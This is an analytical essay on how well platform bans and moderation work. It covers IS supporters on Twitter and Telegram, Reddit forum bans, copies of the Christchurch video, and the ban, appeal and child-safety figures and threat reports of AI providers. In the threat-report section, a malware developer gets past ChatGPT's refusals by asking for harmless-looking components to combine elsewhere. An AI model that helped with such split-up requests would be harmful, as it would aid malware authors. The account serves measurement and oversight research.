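*Disrupting Daesh*, a study of Twitter accounts that supported the jihadist group Islamic State (IS), tracked one round of account suspensions and replacements. On Monday 3 April 2017, IS released its daily batch of propaganda, and 153 accounts, nearly all of them run by supporters, posted links to it. Supporters had created 50 of these accounts that evening just to spread the links. All 153 were still active early on Tuesday, but by midnight only 35% were. Of the 50 throwaway accounts, only 24% were still active. During the day, supporters had opened a similar number of new accounts to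 spread the next batch.

Twitter did not stop the supporters from returning, but it probably reduced their reach (the number of people who saw their posts), because an account that lasts a day has little time to gain followers. Total harm across all services is a separate question, because people could still find the linked material on other sites. Studies of bans usually measure only one of return, reach and total harm, but people often cite the result as if it settled all three.

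### Islamic State supporters on Twitter

Twitter began suspending IS accounts in 2014 and suspended far more of them over the next two years. Some counterterrorism professionals and IS supporters called this futile because users would open new accounts. Berger and Perez (2016) tested this claim in *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter* by monitoring a list of English-speaking supporters from June to October 2015. A supporter maintained the list to help suspended users find each other again, and it grew to more than 1,000 accounts. Between late August and late September, about 1.8% of them disappeared each day, nearly all through suspension. If the risk was the same for every account, each had roughly a 40% chance of suspension within a month.

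Berger and Perez then looked closely at the four users who had returned most often. All four lost followers and posted less over the period. Two of them stayed online for several days after returning but didn't get close to their earlier numbers. Four users are too few to estimate how much a suspension reduces reach. But the average follower count across the whole list levelled out at about 350, so a general loss of interest in IS does not easily explain these four users' decline.

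By early 2017, Twitter was putting much more pressure on pro-IS accounts. *Disrupting Daesh* covers 722 that were active between February and April of that year. Twitter suspended about 65% of them before they were 70 days old, and more than a quarter within five days. The median account had 14 followers, compared with 177 in a 2014 study. The number of accounts had fallen even further. An earlier estimate for late 2014 was 46,000 to 90,000, while the 722 were nearly all of the openly pro-IS accounts with at least one follower. The methods differed, but probably not by enough to explain such a large drop.

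IS was also losing territory in these years, so it would have lost online supporters even without the suspensions. A comparison with 451 accounts that supported other jihadist groups, such as the Taliban, helps separate the two causes. Twitter suspended fewer than 20% of these accounts within 70 days, and they had 13 times as many followers as the IS accounts. This is consistent with suspensions reducing reach. However, the researchers chose the 451 accounts for convenience, and the other groups fared differently in the war than IS did.

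### The move to Telegram

Many IS supporters moved to the messaging app Telegram. GW Today's *Islamic State Supporters Shift From Twitter to Encrypted Messaging* (2017) describes a study of 845,646 tweets by 1,782 English-language accounts, which found that activity on Twitter declined between February 2016 and May 2017. Telegram had introduced public channels in September 2015, and IS opened one within four days. The channel had more than 16,000 followers when Telegram began blocking IS channels after the Paris attacks that November. Supporters then retreated to chat groups that outsiders could not find by searching.

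Islamic State supporters who moved to Telegram lost access to potential recruits. Berger and Perez quote a supporter who complained on Telegram that "[r]arely would you find someone from general public following you" and urged others to return to Twitter and Facebook. *Disrupting Daesh* adds that the Telegram community may have been more committed than the one on Twitter. Follower counts can't show whether a smaller but more committed audience is more or less dangerous.

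Europol, the EU's police agency, later coordinated action against jihadist networks on Telegram in October 2018 and again in November 2019. *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* compares the results, using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 channels and groups.

| | After the 2018 action | After the 2019 action |
|---|---|---|
| New jihadist channels | 12 | 105 |
| Average lifespan | 302 days | 14 days |
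| Average posts per channel per day | 4.6 | 56.8 |

Jihadist activity on Telegram fell sharply after the 2019 action and stayed low, whereas the 2018 action had only a modest effect. Supporters opened almost nine times as many new channels after the 2019 action as after the 2018 one because Telegram kept removing their channels, so a count of new channels alone would wrongly suggest that the 2019 action had failed. The 2019 action also included police work offline, so the study cannot show what the removals would have achieved alone.

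Jihadists then experimented with other services, including Rocket.Chat, TamTam and Hoop Messenger. The fall in activity on Telegram therefore does not measure the fall in total harm, although IS had again lost an established audience. Some groups leave before a platform bans them. After Telegram announced in 2024 that it would cooperate with police, many neo-Nazi groups began moving to a decentralised, encrypted platform, according to ISD's *Telegram's legal changes prompt migration of neo-Nazi accelerationist groups* (2024). Telegram's ban totals would not include these groups.

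### Users who stayed on Reddit

Reddit has sometimes banned a whole forum, called a subreddit, without banning its users. Researchers can then follow the same usernames before and after the ban, which is much harder when the accounts disappear too.

In 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked fat people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) matched each regular user of these forums with a similar user of related forums that Reddit had not banned. After the ban, 21% of the 22,211 r/fatpeoplehate users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matches. Those who stayed posted about as much as their matches did, but their use of hateful words fell by at least 80%.

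The 80% figure probably exaggerates how much people changed. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) points out that the earlier study included posts from the banned forums in its "before" figures. Someone who used slurs only in r/fatpeoplehate would show a 100% decline without behaving any differently elsewhere on Reddit. The word lists also came from the two banned forums, so they were well suited to measuring speech the ban removed directly.

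Di Lizia and Shevchenko avoided this problem by leaving out all comments in the banned forums. They studied Reddit's ban of about 2,000 subreddits in June 2020, using more than 2.1 billion comments from that year, and compared roughly 189,000 affected users with everyone else. The affected users' comments elsewhere on Reddit contained about 20% fewer slurs after the ban. The most active users of the banned forums wrote 10% more comments in other forums. If both changes applied to the same people, their total slurs outside the banned forums would have fallen by about 12%, since 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. They found no sign that users had recreated the forums elsewhere on Reddit.

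This is fairly strong evidence that closing a forum can improve behaviour on the rest of the platform, but weaker evidence about people who left. In February 2020, Reddit stopped most users of r/The_Donald, its largest pro-Trump forum, from posting there. The forum had moved to its own website by the time Reddit banned it four months later.

A minority of users can also get worse even when the average improves. *The Great Ban* (2024) reviews several studies in which activity or toxicity fell overall while some users became more active or more toxic. This is a concern, but individual behaviour varies a lot from month to month, and some people would have become more toxic without any ban. To attribute these increases to the ban, researchers would need to show that they were more common among affected users than among similar users whose forums had stayed open.

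### Communities that left Reddit

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed r/The_Donald and r/Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who say they cannot find a partner, to the websites their leaders set up. They compared activity in the 120 days before and after each move. The table shows how much activity changed at the time of the move, as a share of the earlier daily average.

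| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | −55% | −73% |
| Active users | −65% | −116% |
| Newcomers | −30% | −150% |
| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |

Two of the falls exceed 100% because r/Incels had been growing, so its activity just before the ban was well above its average.

Posts per user rose on r/The_Donald's new site mainly because the forum's most active users had moved there. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for identical usernames on Reddit and the new sites, and found 8,651 for r/The_Donald and 286 for r/Incels. The matched r/The_Donald users had averaged 127 posts on Reddit in the four months before the move, compared with 37 for all users of the forum. After the move, a typical matched user posted about 40% less.

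Horta Ribeiro and colleagues were also reassured that the most active quarter of matched users cut their posting to about 25% of its earlier level. This finding deserves less weight because people chosen for posting unusually often in one period tend to post less in the next. The least active quarter roughly doubled their posting, probably because people chosen for posting unusually rarely tend to post more in the next period.

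The language on the new r/The_Donald site became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as "leftists", the share that software rated as toxic rose by 42%. But the total number of posts fell by 55%. If the same share of posts had mentioned those targets, the number of toxic posts about them would have fallen by about 36%, since 0.45 × 1.42 is roughly 0.64. So the community probably produced less toxic material even though its tone got worse. These figures do not cover what members posted on other services or did offline.

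Other banned communities moved to Voat, a Reddit lookalike with few rules. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted 180 posts and other interactions in Voat's version of FatPeopleHate in the 90 days before Reddit's ban and 46,750 in the 90 days after. The share that talked about moving between platforms fell from 3.8% to 0.6%, though these figures imply that the number of such messages rose from about 7 to about 260. Ahmed did not match usernames across the two sites and cautions that neither activity nor talk of moving proves that particular people moved. Some new arrivals may have discovered Voat through news about the ban.

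A community's social ties seem to affect how well it survives a ban. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) compares FatPeopleHate with GreatAwakening, a forum for followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. The QAnon followers who moved to Voat were much more likely to leave Reddit altogether, and many kept talking to the same people. The bans still reduced the size and activity of both communities.

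Reddit's bans seem to have harmed some people who were already on Voat. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) examines six Voat forums about ordinary subjects such as gaming and technology. Toxicity in these forums doubled over the period of Reddit's four main ban waves, from 2015 to 2020. Newcomers usually made up 60% to 80% of active users, though few became central to the discussions. The researchers could not tell which newcomers had come from banned subreddits, and Voat's lax rules might have attracted hostile people anyway.

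The doubling was serious for people who used Voat to talk about games, but the six matching forums on Reddit had 158 times as much activity. If both sites had started with the same share of toxic posts, doubling Voat's share would have added about as much toxic material as a 0.6% rise in the Reddit forums. Voat was probably more toxic to begin with, so the true figure would be higher, but even a modest improvement on Reddit could outweigh it. Displacement may therefore have made Voat much worse for its users while total harm fell.

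### Altered copies of the Christchurch video

Banning the original abuser sometimes makes little difference because other people continue the abuse. In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed part of the attack on Facebook. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) says Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police. By then it had about 4,000 views, and someone had posted a link to a copy on the message board 8chan. The first user report had arrived 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended, according to Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting*.

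In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked 1.2 million copies of the New Zealand attack video at upload and removed about 300,000 more afterward. Its filters therefore stopped 80% of the copies it found, and a smaller share of all copies. People had cropped, re-recorded or edited the video, and each change could get it past software that looked for earlier versions. Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) reports that the company shared more than 800 visually distinct videos related to the attack with other companies through a common database.

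Copies of the Christchurch mosque attack video kept turning up for years. Six months after the attack, a researcher told the NZ Herald that uploaders were hiding the footage inside clips of video games. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* describes versions still on Facebook a year after the attack, although the company had removed 4.5 million related items. The Spinoff's *Alarm at Twitter inaction over videos of Christchurch mosque terrorist attacks* reports that a copy posted on Twitter in July 2023 had 150,000 views on the day Twitter suspended the account. Users had reported the video two days earlier, but Twitter acted only after New Zealand officials contacted it. Tell MAMA, which monitors anti-Muslim hate in Britain, found that in both 2025 and 2026 a neo-Nazi account on X had posted a version made to look like a video game.

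That one tweet had nearly 40 times as many views as the original had when Facebook removed it. The number of blocked copies is a poor guide to harm because a single copy that gets through can reach more people than thousands that are caught quickly. Isolated discoveries also don't show how common the footage still is. A study by the SPLC, a US civil rights organisation, comes closer to measuring its spread. It uses software that searches more than 20 platforms for matching footage and can recognise clips as short as one second.

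### Why higher costs deter spammers more than states

A spammer needs accounts that earn more than they cost:

Profit per account = daily earnings × days before the ban − price of the account

Suppose a spammer buys accounts for 20 cents each, and each one earns 10 cents a day for five days before the platform bans it. The profit is 30 cents per account. If the platform requires a phone number at sign-up and this raises the price to 60 cents, the spammer loses 10 cents on each account. If the price stays at 20 cents but the platform bans accounts after one day instead of five, the spammer loses the same amount. Either change gives the spammer a reason to stop, or to move to a platform where spam is still profitable.

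Higher account prices may not last, because sellers adapt too and can bring prices back down if they find a cheap supply of phone numbers. A price rise in the first week after a new sign-up rule would show only that the sellers' old method had stopped working. To find out what the rule had achieved, researchers would need to track both the price of working accounts and the prevalence of spam for months.

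IS supporters, by contrast, did not need their accounts to make money. In 2015 they circulated guides to opening Twitter accounts without a verified phone number or email address, by making it look as if they were outside the United States. When Berger and Perez tried this in January 2016, Twitter had closed the loophole. But supporters had also learned to hijack abandoned accounts, and one of them claimed to have more than 52,000 to give away. Accounts probably remained easy to get, but followers were much harder to replace, so suspensions still hurt these users.

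A government has even less reason to care about the price of an account. Its campaign does not have to make a profit, and paying $600 instead of $200 for 1,000 accounts adds little to the salaries of the people who run them. In December 2025 Meta attributed a "persistent" influence operation called Endless Mayfly to an Iranian organisation, the International Union of Virtual Media. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitates the websites of well-known newspapers, also continued after its exposure in 2022, replacing the web addresses it lost.

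Such campaigns can also work without fake accounts. Meta's report describes Russian operators who used freelance social media managers in Africa, who did not know whom they were working for. A rule that makes fake accounts harder to create would do little against real people with established accounts. Roth and Lai (2024), in *Securing Federated Platforms*, argue that platforms should study each persistent group over time and choose how to put pressure on it based on its goals and limits. For a government that wants secrecy, public exposure may do more harm than losing accounts.

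However, a persistent campaign may have little influence. A state-backed network may keep posting for years to almost nobody because its managers want to look busy to their superiors. As with IS supporters on Twitter, whether accounts return and how many people they reach have to be measured separately.

### Why detected returns are a poor measure of recidivism

A company could publish a recidivism rate, the share of banned users who return within a fixed period. Discord, a chat service, does not give one in its *Transparency Report* for March 2025 to March 2026, but it does count disabled accounts: 59,193 for identity abuse, including ban evasion, 1,457,752 for platform manipulation and ban evasion, and another 47.8 million for spam. The first two figures combine ban evasion with other offences, and none of the three shows how many people were behind the accounts. A spammer with 1,000 disabled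 accounts would be counted 1,000 times, and the figures leave out anyone who returned unnoticed.

Even a published recidivism rate would count only the returns a company recognised. Suppose a platform bans 1,000 people and 400 return. Of these, 300 reuse an old name or device, and the platform recognises 90% of them. The other 100 hide their identity, and the platform recognises only 10% of them. It detects 280 returns and reports a recidivism rate of 28%, although the true rate is 40%.

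Now suppose that returning users learn from each other how the platform recognises them. The next time it bans 1,000 people, 400 again return, but 250 of them hide their identity. The platform detects 135 of the 150 who don't hide and 25 of the 250 who do, so its reported return rate drops to 16%. The company might believe that its bans had become a better deterrent, even though the same number of people returned and more of them went undetected.

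Academic studies have the same problem. Berger and Perez could follow their four users because they kept the same display names and similar profiles, presumably so that their followers could find them. A supporter who returned under an unrelated name would have looked like a new user. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues similarly missed anyone who chose a new username after leaving Reddit. *Disrupting Daesh* omits some accounts that Twitter suspended within minutes, before the researchers could record them, so it overstates the average lifespan of an IS account.

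A platform could reduce the error by investigating a random sample of new accounts for links to banned users, though it would still miss people who had hidden every link. Measuring displacement would require several services to compare their findings, since none can see what a user does after leaving.

These distortions affect estimates of how often banned users return more than estimates of how many people they reach. A banned propagandist who opens a new account must either hide it from old followers or risk exposure by telling them about it. This is a large part of why bans worked as well as they did against IS on Twitter. Someone banned from an AI service has no followers to lose and can ask the same question from a new account.

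## The totals AI providers publish: bans, appeals and legal filings

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the six months before. It publishes its ban total twice a year on its Transparency Hub page, along with the numbers of appeals and overturned bans. In the table, the figures for late 2024 come from Anthropic (2025) and the latest ones from Anthropic (2026). The last three columns are calculated by division.

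| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

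### Why the appeal figures are not error rates

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic overturned 3.3% of the bans that users appealed, or 0.12% of all bans. Many banned users never appeal, so neither figure measures the share of bans that were wrong.

The published figures are consistent with very different rates of mistaken bans. If 5% of the 1.45 million bans were wrong (72,500), one in 20 of the wrongly banned users appealed, and Anthropic granted 47% of their appeals, it would have overturned about 1,700 bans. It would also have overturned about 1,700 if only 0.15% of the bans were wrong (2,175), 90% of the wrongly banned users appealed, and Anthropic granted 87% of their appeals.

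Agarwal and colleagues' method, which treats successful appeals as a minimum count of mistakes, implies that at least about 0.12% of bans were mistaken. The true share could be lower, because some of the 1,700 reversals may concern bans from before July, and Anthropic may have let some guilty users back in as a second chance.

The 2026 figures are more informative because the three counts did not all grow at the same rate. Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while overturned bans rose 25-fold. Appeals reached 398,000, but they should have stayed near 52,000 if the extra 10 million bans had mostly hit throwaway accounts that software opened in bulk, because few of the owners would have appealed. Either the new bans fell on ordinary users about as often as the old ones did, or people who open accounts in bulk have also automated their appeals. The higher success rate of appeals slightly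 favours the first explanation.

That success rate tripled, to 10.6%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned more people on grounds that are easy to disprove. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports that by April the company had begun asking some users to verify their identity, and that its listed grounds for a ban include being under 18. A mistaken ban for being under 18 is easier to disprove than one for requesting malware, because an adult can show a passport.

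### Bans for reasons other than misuse

Anthropic's total also includes conduct that harms nobody. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only Usage Policy violations as grounds for enforcement. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added violations of its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use Claude. A student using Claude for homework in an unsupported country therefore counts the same in the total as someone using it to write ransomware.

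Anthropic may have begun counting such bans in late 2025, or it may have always counted them and only then listed the reason. If it began counting them then, part of the rise from 690,000 to 1.45 million comes from the wider definition. The wording did not change again before the later jump to 11.4 million, so that increase needs another explanation, which Anthropic does not give.

The hub also does not give the number of active accounts, so readers cannot work out whether an account was more likely to be banned in 2026 than in 2025. The number of users may have grown a great deal. Anthropic may also have blocked a large region more thoroughly, or begun banning accounts that it would earlier have suspended (the published total covers only bans). Any of these changes would raise the total even if attempts at fraud had not increased.

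### Anthropic's child-safety reports

Anthropic's reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which cover only child sexual exploitation, have grown even faster than its bans. Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. It gives 15,079 for the first half of 2026, but that figure counts reports, each of which can include several pieces of content.

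The jump from 613 to 5,005 coincided with a change in detection. Anthropic's description of its methods had mentioned only hash matching and now added classifiers. It would be natural to credit the classifiers with the increase, but the 2026 figures, the first to separate the two methods, make that doubtful. Hash matching produced 12,614 of the reports and the classifier for new material only 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar offences. (These figures fall 254 short of the total, and Anthropic does not account for the rest.)

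A year earlier, hash matching alone had produced the 613. It now produced about 20 times as many, and the classifier accounts for only about 14% of the growth between the two periods. If the classifier's share of the total was similar in late 2025, it contributed about 670 of the 5,005.

So most of the increase came from a method Anthropic already had, and the published figures cannot show why that method's count rose. More people may have uploaded pictures, the company may have scanned more of its products, or its list of known hashes may have grown. A looser matching setting would also raise the count, as Amazon's million false reports showed.

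### Growth, features and detection at OpenAI

OpenAI's CyberTipline reports rose 79-fold, from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026.

OpenAI explains in its notes to the 2025 figures that it may file several reports about the same user or picture, for instance when a picture turns up in several accounts. It also counts supplements, which give NCMEC more information about especially serious cases. The 75,027 reports covered 74,559 pieces of content, but the content total can include the same picture many times, so neither figure shows the number of offenders or different pictures.

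Growth in users cannot explain most of the 79-fold rise. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) reports that ChatGPT passed 100 million users within months of its launch in November 2022. If it had only that many in early 2024, matching the rise would have required nearly eight billion users, about the world's population. Even if the number of users had grown fivefold, reports per user would still have risen about 16-fold.

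Better detection is a likelier cause. OpenAI announced its partnership with Thorn in April 2024, according to its DSA report for that year, so Thorn's classifiers were not yet scanning uploads for at least part of the period covered by the 947 reports. New features probably contributed too, since each new place to upload pictures is another place where OpenAI can find illegal ones. OpenAI's DSA report for 2025 covers Sora, a video generator that accepts pictures and videos as prompts and does not appear among the services in the 2024 report.

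User growth could explain most of the 69% rise in reports from 2025 to 2026, though it could explain little of the earlier increase. ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025 and 185.6 million a year later, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. That 54% rise in users means the number of reports per user appears to have risen by only about a tenth. The comparison is rough because the periods differ by three months and EU search users are a poor stand-in for everyone who uploads pictures.

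Another break in the series may be coming. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new classifier that, by its own estimate, flags 48% fewer user-uploaded images while finding about as much abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If a company published its flag counts, they would fall by nearly half with no change in abuse. OpenAI's reports to NCMEC should be affected much less if people still check flagged images before the company reports them, as they did in 2024. But OpenAI also introduced a warning that pauses a user's account for 24 hours after an attempt to find abusive material, with account closure or a report to the authorities as later steps. Reports and bans could then fall because some users stop after the warning, or because OpenAI now waits longer before it reports or bans them.

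The filings are evidence of crime by users, but weaker evidence of what AI adds to it. Most of Anthropic's reports concern uploaded pictures that were already on a list of known abuse material. The user may have wanted Claude to alter or describe the picture, but the totals do not show whether Claude did. The reports are probably still useful to the police. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 12 companies NCMEC named for reports that mostly failed to show where the offence took place.

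### Requests from governments and referrals to the police

OpenAI also publishes how often governments ask it for user data. In the first half of 2026 it received 146 requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. The company refers cases to law enforcement too, and made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for that figure. Without the number of cases its reviewers considered, or the figure for an earlier quarter, readers can't tell whether 200 referrals reflect a cautious policy or a lax one.

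The government requests could help OpenAI estimate how much misuse it detects. AI providers lack an outside list of misuse to compare with their own, but some of these requests concern people whom the police suspected independently of the provider. OpenAI could set aside requests about victims and witnesses, and about suspects whose conversations had nothing to do with the offence, then check how many of the remaining accounts it had already flagged. If it had flagged 30 of 100 accounts whose owners had used ChatGPT to plan a crime, its recall for such cases would be about 30%. The estimate would cover only criminals whom the police had caught, but it would not depend on OpenAI's own detection.

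### How a form for platforms fits a chatbot

Both companies also file reports under the DSA, using the same template as Facebook and TikTok. OpenAI's latest report covers all of 2025 and includes ChatGPT, its search feature, customised versions of ChatGPT called GPTs, Sora and a developer forum. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and includes only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law. Anthropic says the format is "not always suitable" for such a service.

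OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company records warnings to users as suspensions of the service, so the suspension total includes people who never lost access. OpenAI also counts each action separately, so hiding a shared conversation and closing the account behind it count as two actions, even if there was only one violation. It sorts complaints by what the complainant alleged, even when reviewers found a different violation or none.

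OpenAI's response times can also be misleading. For a broad category such as the protection of minors, OpenAI takes the median time for each subcategory and then the median of those medians, however many complaints each subcategory received. Suppose one subcategory has 10,000 complaints with a median of one hour, and another has ten complaints with a median of 99 hours. The category's figure would be 50 hours, although the median across all the complaints would be about one hour.

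Anthropic's figures also include web addresses that its outside search provider blocked at Anthropic's direction. Blocking them keeps illegal pages out of Claude's answers, but the blocked material came from websites rather than users, so a monthly rise in blocked addresses does not mean that misuse rose.

The largest omission from these totals is refusals. In the text accompanying its report, Anthropic describes Claude's training to recognise and decline harmful requests, but treats it as separate from the moderation the report counts. Refusal has no real counterpart on a social network, but it may be a chatbot's most important safeguard. Suppose users ask for malware 100,000 times, and a new model refuses 95,000 of these requests where the old one refused 60,000. Harmful answers would fall from 40,000 to 5,000, but the number of moderation actions could stay the same.

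In an internal test described in OpenAI's 2024 report, a new version of the company's moderation model scored 42% better on the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a classifier performs across all possible thresholds. This is a relative gain, so the score could have risen from 0.50 to 0.71 or from 0.20 to 0.28. The figure also doesn't show how many violations the model missed at the threshold OpenAI used.

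### ChatGPT in the DSA's strictest tier

The DSA places heavier duties on search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission designates them. Anthropic reported that Claude's EU users were "well below" that number for the six months to October 2025. ChatGPT is far above it. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027, OpenAI must begin to assess and reduce the risks its service poses in areas such as illegal content, minors and elections.

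Before the Commission's decision, Lorente and Gardhouse had argued that ChatGPT should count as a hybrid of search engine and platform, because it searches the web like Google but also stores what users type and lets them share customised GPTs. The Commission designated it only as a search engine, which may matter for misuse. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation rests on 159.1 million search users, while many conversations involve no search. A request for help with a phishing email is one example. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a "related system", but the Commission has not settled the question.

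Designation also brings independent audits and data access for researchers. Vetted researchers can ask for internal data if their project concerns systemic risks in the EU. Other researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which includes very little from private conversations. On Facebook, the same right covers public posts, where much of the abuse takes place.

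### Estimates from sampled conversations

Neither Anthropic's hub nor OpenAI's transparency page shows how common misuse is. The closest published figures are about users in distress. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts.

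The two figures differ partly because one counts users and the other counts messages. Someone who sends 100 messages in a week and mentions suicide in one of them counts fully towards the share of users, but only 1% of their messages count towards the share of messages. The choice of measure would matter just as much for misuse. A fraudster who sends 10,000 requests from one account barely affects the share of users, while a thousand people who each make one forbidden request barely affect the share of messages. A provider that published only one figure could miss a large change in the other.

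If Anthropic also estimated prevalence from the share of Claude's conversations that Claude itself flags as misuse, the estimate would be far too high. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves misuse. With the 78% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate that Zhang and colleagues reported, Claude would flag about 1.08% of conversations, nearly eleven times the true share.

A second check would remove most of this error. Reviewers could label a random sample of the flagged conversations, about one in 14 of which would be real misuse in this example, and scale up the result. They would also need to label some conversations the method didn't flag and give each the right weight, as Pinterest does with posts.

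### What researchers have asked for

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called on AI companies to publish transparency reports. They wanted each company to explain how it defines and detects each kind of harmful output, and to report how often each kind occurred. They also wanted companies to describe their enforcement and other safeguards and analyze how well each worked. The harms they listed included some that don't involve misuse, such as wrong medical advice and defamation that nobody had requested. For open-weight models, they wanted reports from the companies that host them online.

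They argued that this would be affordable because a company need only examine a small sample. A small random sample is enough for common problems such as wrong advice, but it can easily miss the rarest misuse. For the rarest misuse, counts of confirmed cases, with a description of how the company looked for them, would be more informative than a prevalence of zero.

OpenAI and Anthropic now meet part of the request by publishing rules, describing their detection methods and giving totals for some actions. They still do not publish the frequency of misuse or any estimate of how much of it their systems miss. Anthropic does not break down its ban figures by reason, and OpenAI's transparency page gives no ban total.

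The breakdown would probably be the easiest of these to supply, since Anthropic needs to know why it banned an account to judge an appeal. It would also help readers interpret changes in the number of bans. Suppose 300,000 of the 1.45 million bans in late 2025 were for fraud, malware and other harmful uses. If the figure for early 2026 was still 300,000, nearly all the growth in bans came from enforcing rules about age, location or terms of service. If it was 3 million, Anthropic either faced far more misuse or had become much better at finding it.

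## What AI providers' threat reports show about misuse

Threat reports describe what banned users were doing, which ban totals do not, but they cover only a tiny selection of those users. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company stopped and reported on more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. By comparison, Anthropic was banning over 100,000 accounts a month in 2025.

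### How a case gets into a threat report

A case appears in a company's threat report only if the operators used that company's model, something drew attention to them, investigators found enough evidence to explain what they were doing, and the company considered the case worth publishing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, acknowledges that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity the company has found.

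Suppose 1,000 groups use a chatbot for hacking, and 50 of them do something new. If the company publishes ten of those 50 cases and ten of the other 950, half the cases in its report will be new, even though only 5% of the groups did something new. A reader who treated the report as a representative sample would badly overestimate how much hacking had changed.

Careless operators are also easier to catch. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes workers at a Cambodian romance scam who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". In a 2025 hacking case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly used to send phishing messages. A careful criminal who only asks for a translation or a fix to ordinary code looks like any other user. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone" and tries to judge them by the user's behaviour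 over time.

Threat reports are better evidence of what people asked a model to do than of what happened next. The romance scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, because its main source was what the scammers had typed, including some status reports for their supervisors, which they had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

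### OpenAI's reports from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's October 2024 report covered attempts to influence elections in the United States, Rwanda, India and the EU. None of them went viral, according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI*. By October 2025 the company had enough cases to look for trends, and its main finding was that people who misuse ChatGPT usually add it to their existing methods. A scam centre in Myanmar, for instance, used it to write fraudulent messages, draw up schedules, and assign desks and dormitory places.

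In that report's three hacking cases, OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the attackers new abilities. The model refused clearly malicious requests, so a Russian-speaking malware developer asked for components that looked harmless on their own and probably combined them elsewhere.

This finding is limited because OpenAI could not see how well the finished programs worked. It also leaves out gains in speed. An attacker who can write convincing emails in three languages in an hour instead of a week has no novel ability but can reach many more victims.

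OpenAI also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to carry them out. This ratio may be too high, because a request to check a suspicious message is easier to recognise than a scammer's request for a translation. If OpenAI recognised every request to check a scam but only a third of the scammers' requests, equal numbers of each would appear as a ratio of three to one.

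Four OpenAI reports from 2026 deal mainly with scams and covert propaganda. The company rates propaganda campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One to Category Six. Category One is for activity that stays on one platform and does not spread beyond the campaign's own accounts. Most of the campaigns had little success. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that probably came from China. One blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and the other attacked US tariffs. Most of the posts drew little or no response, and OpenAI put the activity in Category One.

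The February report suggests why AI-written text helps propagandists so little. Some posts from a network linked to Russia received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the posting accounts mattered more than the use of AI. Propagandists could already produce text cheaply before ChatGPT, but they still have trouble getting an audience.

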